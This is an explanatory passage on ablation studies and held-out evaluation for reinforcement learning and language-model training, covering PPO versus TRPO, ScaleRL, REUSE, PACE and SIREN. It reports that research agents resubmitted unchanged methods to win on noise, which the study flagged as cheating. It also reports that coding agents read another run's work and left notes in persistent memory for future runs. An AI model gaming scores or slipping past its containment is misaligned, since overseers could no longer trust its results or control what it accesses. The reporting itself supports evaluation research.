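PPO became popular partly because it outperformed an earlier algorithm called TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Both try to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, while PPO uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far. Many people believed clipping explained PPO's better results.

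In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) identified nine details in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They first ran a factorial ablation of four of them, training all 16 combinations with five seeds and choosing a separate learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, lowering the learning rate and the choice of initial weights all had large effects, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest scores.

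They then trained both algorithms with and without the details on simulated robots, using at least 80 trained agents for each average.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Walker2d, PPO's full advantage over TRPO is 501 points. Changing the algorithm first gives −56 for the algorithm and +557 for the details. Adding the details first gives +259 for the details and +242 for the algorithm. In either order, the details account for more than half of PPO's advantage on all three tasks, which supports the main claim that they were responsible for most of it.

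The choice of algorithm mattered on Humanoid, so Engstrom and colleagues go too far in saying that it makes no significant difference when both algorithms have the details or both lack them. With the details, TRPO scored 1,030 and PPO scored 806, and their 95% intervals are far apart. Without the details, PPO led by 88 points. The better algorithm therefore depends on the details, and averaging the two effects would hide this. TRPO may also have had a tuning advantage, because the researchers searched for the best details for it but used a standard set for PPO.

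They also tried removing clipping from PPO and searching again for the best details. Scores fell by 425 points on Walker2d and 142 on Hopper, and rose by 25 on Humanoid. This leave-one-out test with retuning suggests that clipping was useful on some tasks, even though it wasn't the main reason for PPO's success.

Which of the two algorithms is better remains uncertain. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that TRPO consistently beat PPO, both with and without such details, in results averaged over five runs. Both studies found that the details improved PPO, so that conclusion is more secure than any ranking of the two algorithms.

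### Final performance and efficiency

The most expensive published ablations of reinforcement learning for language models are probably those by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They wanted to know whether each change raised the score that a model would eventually reach or just got it there sooner. To separate the two, they fitted this curve to each run:

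pass rate = starting rate + (A − starting rate) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far. A is the pass rate that the model approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A comparison at one budget can easily get the long-run winner wrong. Khatri and colleagues trained one version with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer and another with a limit of about 32,000. For the first, A was 0.610 and M was 2,542 GPU hours. For the second, A was 0.645 and M was 11,272. Assuming that both start from a pass rate of 0.30, their fitted curves give roughly these results:

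| GPU hours | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at around 35,000 GPU hours. A team that stopped both runs at 16,000 would correctly find that shorter answers were better at that budget, but would choose the wrong version for a longer run. The fitted curves can predict the crossing early if the fits are good. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

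Khatri and colleagues first tested changes by adding them to a baseline and training, usually for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU hours. The two designs gave very different results for some components.

One example is a fix for numerical precision. The system used separate programs to generate answers and to train the model, and small rounding differences made them compute different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers added this fix to the baseline, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference.

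This is probably because other parts of ScaleRL have some of the same effect. The baseline's loss function was very sensitive to rounding differences, and ScaleRL uses CISPO instead. (CISPO is the loss function that collapsed in Li's experiments with small models.) But the two tests also differed in length. The curves leave out the first 1,500 GPU hours, and the baseline became unstable after about 3,500, so the estimate of 0.52 is probably based on about 13 evaluations.

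Replacing CISPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also made little difference to A in the finished recipe, although CISPO had been far better in the earlier tests. In most of the leave-one-out runs, A stayed within the study's margin of error of 0.02, estimated from three repeats of ScaleRL. The researchers therefore set A to its average across the runs, refitted the curves, and compared B, which was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO.

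That difference is hard to interpret. Fixing A forces any small difference in final performance to show up as a difference in efficiency, and Khatri and colleagues give no margin of error for B, which they say is difficult to estimate. They recommend keeping components that seem redundant, since some prevent failures in other setups. That is reasonable for a recipe that many people will reuse, but a team training only this model could probably simplify it.

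The leave-one-out versions kept ScaleRL's other settings, so these results may still overstate what some parts contribute. Retuning would have been infeasible at this scale because the 180 runs in the earlier calculation, at 16,000 GPU hours each, would take 2.9 million GPU hours, about seven times the whole study's total.

### Whether small ablations predict large runs

Most teams run ablations on small models or in short runs and apply the results to large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that this works for some changes and fails badly for others. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, using models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which took more compute for both to reach, it needed 29 times as much. By contrast, the combined effect of the four newer Transformer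 components hardly changed with scale.

An ablation at the smallest size would therefore have shown that the Transformer was an improvement but greatly understated the gain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change could even make small models worse and large ones better, so a team that tests ideas only on small models might never discover it.

Their estimates for large models are much less certain. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360× from all the changes they considered. Varying the difference in slope between the Transformer and LSTM curves by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves anchored to a measured result. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might change the slope.

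The choice of baseline matters even more when effects change with scale. Suppose a lab trains a larger model every year, always with the same improvement to the standard Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while the gain over a standard Transformer would stay at 2×. Someone using the LSTM as a baseline would report rapid progress in algorithms, although the lab had changed only the amount of compute.

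Effects can also shrink as training data grows. Stern and colleagues gave some models synthetic training on top of ordinary text and tuned the initialization for each method. The synthetic training helped when the models had 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. By contrast, the precision fix in ScaleRL hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a much larger one called Scout, so a team that dropped it after the smaller test would have missed the benefit in the larger model.

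Some evidence suggests that small runs can predict larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) used small experiments in two game environments to predict performance, the best hyperparameters and the best use of compute for runs up to 100 times as large. The predictions were accurate, although in one game the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute. The study scaled up only one algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the better of two algorithms at a small scale will still be better at a large one. Li's reversed rankings of RLHF methods are a reason to doubt that it will.

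A sensible compromise is to run the ablation at two or three model sizes. If the effect stays about the same as the model grows, it is reasonable to expect a similar effect in a somewhat larger model. If it shrinks with each increase in size, the team should expect a smaller effect in the final run, however convincing the smallest test was.

### Keeping a record that others can check

A team that plans to run ablations should test one change at a time while developing the model, because separating the effects of combined changes later means training more versions. The exception is interdependent changes, such as a larger batch size and its matching learning rate. A team can test these together, as long as it records that both changed and nobody later credits the gain to the batch size alone.

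The team should also retrain the baseline whenever the code changes, rather than copy its score from an old log or someone else's paper. In Engstrom and colleagues' study, for example, PPO scored 2,513 on Hopper, while a published result for OpenAI's PPO program was 2,316. TRPO with the details would seem to be 150 points better than PPO if compared with the published figure, but it scored 47 points lower than the PPO agents trained in the same study, a difference small enough to be chance.

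The log should record each run's full configuration, code version, seed, evaluation data and score, and the reason the run stopped. Teams may have to set up part of this process themselves. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 14 software frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning and found that only five had a specific mechanism for deciding which model version to accept.

Failed runs belong in the log too. In Khatri and colleagues' early tests, CISPO was only slightly better than another loss function, GSPO, but several GSPO runs suddenly got worse partway through training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers could recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, but with Scout the problem kept coming back. Logging only the successful runs would have made the two loss functions look almost equally good.

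## Held-out comparisons: confirming a gain on data the tuning never used

Teams usually score every version in an ablation on the development set they used for tuning, so they can credit a gain to the right component and still be wrong about the gain itself. A held-out comparison checks whether the gain is real by scoring the finished versions on data that wasn't used for tuning.

### The procedure

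1. Set aside the held-out data before any tuning. Near-duplicate questions, or several prompts from the same user, should all go on the same side of the split.
2. Tune both the new method and the baseline on the development set, with tuning budgets as similar as possible.
3. Freeze both configurations. Write down the number of seeds, the main score and the statistical test too, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.
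4. Train both versions again with new seeds.
5. Score all the new models once on the held-out set.
6. Compare the two versions question by question, and report the difference with its margin of error.

To claim that a new loss function works better, a team needs fresh training runs, not just a held-out test of the model that scored best during tuning. That model may have scored best because of a lucky training run. If so, it will also do well on held-out data, even if the next run of the same recipe doesn't. A team that plans to ship that exact model can test it directly.

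An automated system can enforce the written plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents write a short paper about each training method before running it, and stored a version that the agents couldn't change after seeing the result.

The held-out data also has to be inaccessible to the agents doing the tuning. Askarbekuly and colleagues found coding agents reading another run's work through a shared code history and leaving notes for "future runs" in memory that persisted after the session. An agent with that much freedom might find a held-out file even if its instructions never mention one. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents' access to the held-out data.

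### How many questions a comparison needs

The answer depends mostly on how often the two models disagree, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the new model alone is right on 11% of questions and the old model alone is right on 9%. They disagree on 20% of questions, and the new model leads by 2 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs:

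questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × disagreement rate / gain²

= 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.02² = 3,920

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a measured difference must reach to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin the true difference needs to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

| True gain | Questions at 10% disagreement | Questions at 20% disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
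| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |

At 20% disagreement, a 500-question test such as MATH500 can reliably detect gains of about 5.6 points. On AIME'24, which has 30 questions, the gain would have to be about 23 points.

The pairing greatly reduces the data needed. If models with accuracies of 60% and 62% answered different questions, the team would need about 9,300 questions for each model.

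McNemar's test compares the two models on the questions that only one of them gets right. With 3,900 questions, the team might find 429 that only the new model gets right and 351 that only the old model gets right. The difference is 78 questions, or 2.0 points. Its standard error is the square root of the total number of disagreements, √780, or about 28 questions, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

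All these figures are for two particular trained models. To find out whether one recipe is better than another, the team has to include the variation between seeds:

standard error = √(disagreement rate / questions + 2 × (standard deviation between seeds)² / seeds per version)

Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.71 points. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With three seeds per version, training noise alone gives a standard error of 0.82, so no number of questions would be enough. Five seeds per version would need about 18,000 questions, and ten would need about 6,400. (These figures treat the variation between seeds as known, which is optimistic. They also ignore the fact that averaging over seeds smooths out some of the disagreement, which is pessimistic.)

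Askarbekuly and colleagues faced a similar limit with three runs per agent. In their first study, every Codex run beat every Claude run, but a one-sided rank test on six runs can't give a p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three.

### What RLHF teams have to hold out

Since new prompts don't remove a judge's bias, an RLHF team has to hold out the source of the judgements as well.

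The held-out prompts should not appear in the preference data, the policy's training or any comparison used to choose a checkpoint. If a reward model has already learned which answers people liked for a prompt, a good score on that prompt is weak evidence of performance on new prompts.

The people who rate the final answers shouldn't be the ones who labelled the preference data. A reward model learns its labellers' tastes, and a policy trained on its scores may produce answers that suit those labellers in particular. Having too few raters also makes the measured win rate less certain. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 comparisons, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If the win rate varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 5 points, using only five raters adds a standard error of 2.2 points, more than the comparisons themselves contribute. With twenty raters,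 this falls to 1.1 points.

If a model judges the final answers, it should be one that wasn't used during development to label preference pairs, supply rewards, filter training data, help choose settings or do anything else. A judge built from the same base model or preference data as the reward model is also a poor choice.

### Holding out whole benchmarks

Fresh questions from the same benchmark show whether a team has fitted its model to particular questions. The model may still have learned the benchmark's format or a narrow version of the skill the benchmark tests. To check for this, the team needs a different benchmark for the same skill.

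The team behind Tülu 3, an open family of models released in 2024, divided its benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. The team used the development suite to choose data, algorithms and hyperparameters, and didn't look at scores on the unseen suite while developing the models. The clearest warning of overfitting was in instruction following. The development suite included IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys constraints such as a word limit, and the models scored far lower on an unseen test with different constraints. This suggests that they had learned IFEval's constraints better than the general skill, though the new constraints may also have been harder. In 2025 some of the same researchers released IFBench, a benchmark with new constraints, and found signs of the same overfitting in many other models.

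Chen and colleagues applied the idea to research by AI agents in an August 2026 experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten failures out of small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks and could see their models' scores on them, but never saw the test questions. The researchers withheld one more benchmark for each failure and never told the agents it existed.

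The method with the best development score beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The variety of development benchmarks seems to have mattered, since methods tuned on only one didn't generalize.

The study included two further tests. One applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the other used Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to provoke bad behavior. To choose methods for these tests, the researchers picked the leading candidate with the highest score on the withheld benchmark. They acknowledge that the benchmark was a validation set for that choice. The tests on larger models used the same benchmark again, so some of its quirks may have carried over. Petri is the better test because it is more independent: the researchers didn't use it to select anything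 in the main experiment. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

Petri was no longer held out in the later experiments. Agents tuned against it when they worked on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts on the early Opus version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is a development score, so it is probably somewhat too high.

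The comparison with human researchers also relied on development scores. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But an agent result of this kind is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours for a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues note both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Scoring the winning human and AI methods on the withheld benchmarks would remove much of the agents' advantage from lucky scores, but not from more tuning.

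Some agents exploited noise on purpose. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

### Reusing one evaluation set safely

A single final test doesn't suit an automated system that has to accept or reject changes for hundreds of rounds. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a procedure that lets such a system consult the same evaluation set in every round and still limits its errors over the whole run.

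A system can accept a useless change because it picked the luckiest of several candidates in a round, ran tests in many rounds, or designed later candidates around earlier results on the same questions. Standard corrections for multiple tests can handle the first two problems, but not the third.

REUSE deals with that dependence by restricting feedback. The model proposing changes can use separate development data freely, but its only feedback from the evaluation set is which candidate, if any, REUSE accepted in each round.

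Suppose the system is in round ten, tests one candidate per round and has accepted two so far. The two acceptances could have fallen in 36 different pairs of earlier rounds. For any one of these histories, the evaluation set has no further influence on what the system proposes next, so an ordinary test of the next candidate would be valid. REUSE makes the test strict enough to cover every possible history. The one-bit feedback in Bertran and colleagues' compression study relied on similar counting, but it set limits on the number of rounds and improvements in advance, which REUSE does not need.

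For each candidate, REUSE counts the questions that only the candidate gets right and those that only the current version gets right. It then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as favorable to the candidate. To pass, this probability must be below a share of the following allowance:

error allowance = α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1))

Here α is the tolerated chance of any error during the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far, and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place the p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The allowances for all possible rounds, histories and candidates add up to at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that all the changes the system accepts are real improvements.

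With one candidate per round, the first gets 0.05 / (2 × 2) = 0.0125. In round ten, after two acceptances, the allowance is:

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36) = 0.00000105

That is about one in a million. REUSE uses part of each allowance for the test and the rest for a cautious estimate of how large the gain is. Adding up these estimates gives a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, which the system keeps for auditing but doesn't show to the model making proposals. If the split is even, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is roughly:

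√(2 × disagreement rate × ln(2 / error allowance) / questions)

With 2,000 questions and 10% disagreement, the required gain is 2.3 points in the first round and 3.8 points in round ten after two acceptances. The allowance is about 12,000 times smaller by then, but the required gain is only about two thirds larger. With eight candidates per round, the required gains would be 2.7 and 4.5 points.

### What REUSE found in practice

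Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a tabular classification task, predicting whether a patch of land has a particular type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to an ordinary classifier's settings, input features or model type. They repeated every run with 30 seeds and checked each accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples that no method used. They called an acceptance false if the change did not improve performance on those examples. The results below are for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

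| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | Share false | Final gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best candidate in the round, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Population-based search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 |
| Paired test at the 5% level for each candidate | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| Paired test with a Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

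The population-based search had the highest share of false acceptances, at 20.7%. With 10,000 evaluation examples, picking the best candidate still led to 71 false acceptances over the 30 runs, and REUSE again had none.

However, the false acceptances did little harm to the final classifier. Picking the best candidate each round produced essentially the same final gain as REUSE at both sizes of evaluation set. The other rules without statistical control produced smaller gains, but they also searched differently, so false acceptances may not be the reason. For picking the best candidate, the final gain measured on the evaluation set was too high by only 0.43 points out of about 7.

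The account of how the classifier improved was more distorted. A typical run's log would list 13 changes as successful, though two or three of them had no effect or made the classifier slightly worse. Someone using that log to choose ideas for another project would often choose badly.

Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that their correction for different histories was necessary, because the Bonferroni rule, which ignores that problem, also had no false acceptances. The Bonferroni rule did worse with small evaluation sets because it divided the 5% evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons, which left too little for each. REUSE allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni rule's final gain was 6.90 points, not far below REUSE's 7.19.

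This task probably also suited REUSE because a few big steps produced nearly all the improvement, with accepted changes worth an average of 2.2 points each. Late in the tuning of a language model, when most real gains are a few tenths of a point, REUSE would reject nearly every change unless the evaluation set were very large. The researchers name model post-training as a natural next step but haven't tested it.

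### Testing each candidate separately

A less strict approach limits the error for each candidate and accepts that mistakes will add up over the run. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of money and bets half of its current total on the candidate whenever the candidate and the current version disagree on a question. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The system accepts the candidate if the total reaches 20.

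If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The system can therefore check after every question and stop early. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, as are ten wins and one loss. But this one-in-20 limit applies to each candidate separately, so a system that tests 100 useless changes might accept as many as five on average.

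ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen models whose instructions an AI system repeatedly edited, using a development set of 40 questions. In one experiment where no large improvement was available, a simple rule that kept every edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run on mathematics questions, and 72% to 100% of these were false improvements. PACE accepted at most 0.3 edits per run on average. Under the simple rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the losses for the larger models were either zero or too noisy to interpret.

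Those percentages are less precise than they look. An edit counted as false if it brought no improvement on 120 audit questions, so edits that made no difference were also counted. If an edit changes the outcome on 5% of questions, its measured effect has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so some of the edits counted as false may have helped a little.

PACE is also cautious enough to reject some real improvements. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate leads by at least eight questions, which is 20 points on a 40-question set if the test uses each question once. When ZayxShawn planted a real improvement of about 18 points, the average gain with PACE was 14. PACE would almost never accept a 2-point improvement. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well in the main experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from comparing candidates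 on the same questions and requiring strong evidence. Stopping early mainly saves computation.

Sun and colleagues' 5% test for each candidate was a fixed-size version of the same idea. It had four false acceptances in 30 runs with 2,000 examples and three in 30 runs with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, it reached a final gain of 7.23 points, about the same as REUSE. The simpler test may therefore be enough for a team that can tolerate an occasional useless change.

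### Correcting the winner's score

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* addresses the different problem of what score to report after a search has ended. Its method, SIREN, scores the search's shortlist of prompts or programs on separate questions. It randomly divides those questions in half ten times, each time using one half to set each candidate's weight and the other half to measure performance. The reported score is the average over the ten splits.

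In tests with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, the winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. The reference value is the performance of a rule that chooses a candidate at random, with better candidates slightly more likely, and not the winner's true performance. At the setting used, a candidate that is 5 points more accurate is only about 5% more likely to be chosen, so the rule performs much like an average member of the shortlist. A good winner should beat it, so the gap alone doesn't show a severe winner's curse.

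The researchers also compared each score with fresh-data performance under its own rule. The winner's score was off by an average of 0.22 points and SIREN's by 0.24. For a team that will deploy the winner, SIREN's correction would mostly switch the estimate from the winner's performance to performance under SIREN's rule. The study covers prompt tuning, so its figures don't include the noise from retraining a model.

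Repeated splitting is still useful when a team has too little data for a separate held-out set. The team can choose the winner on one half of the data, measure it on the other, and average the results over many splits. The margins of error can be unreliable when candidates are nearly tied. In one of the paper's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the selection rule always took the top candidate.

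### Finding the cause of a confirmed gain

A held-out set can confirm that a new version is better, but it can't show which change made it better. For example, the 2.4-point gap between a new method tuned over thirty trials and an equally good baseline tuned over three would persist on new data, and the team might still wrongly credit the method for it.

The same is true of changes that pass REUSE. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each proposal could alter two components at once, and testing both together can't separate their effects.

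Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' logs, complex methods had higher scores, but this doesn't establish that complexity helped. Their agents' methods became more complex over time, and later methods were better for other reasons as well. When the researchers compared methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

To confirm a gain and find its cause, a team can retrain its ablation versions with new seeds and score them on the held-out set along with the two main versions. It has to choose these versions before seeing any held-out scores. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If the team tests the removal of five components, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.01. Detecting a 2-point effect when two versions disagree on 20% of questions then takes about 5,800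 questions instead of about 3,900.
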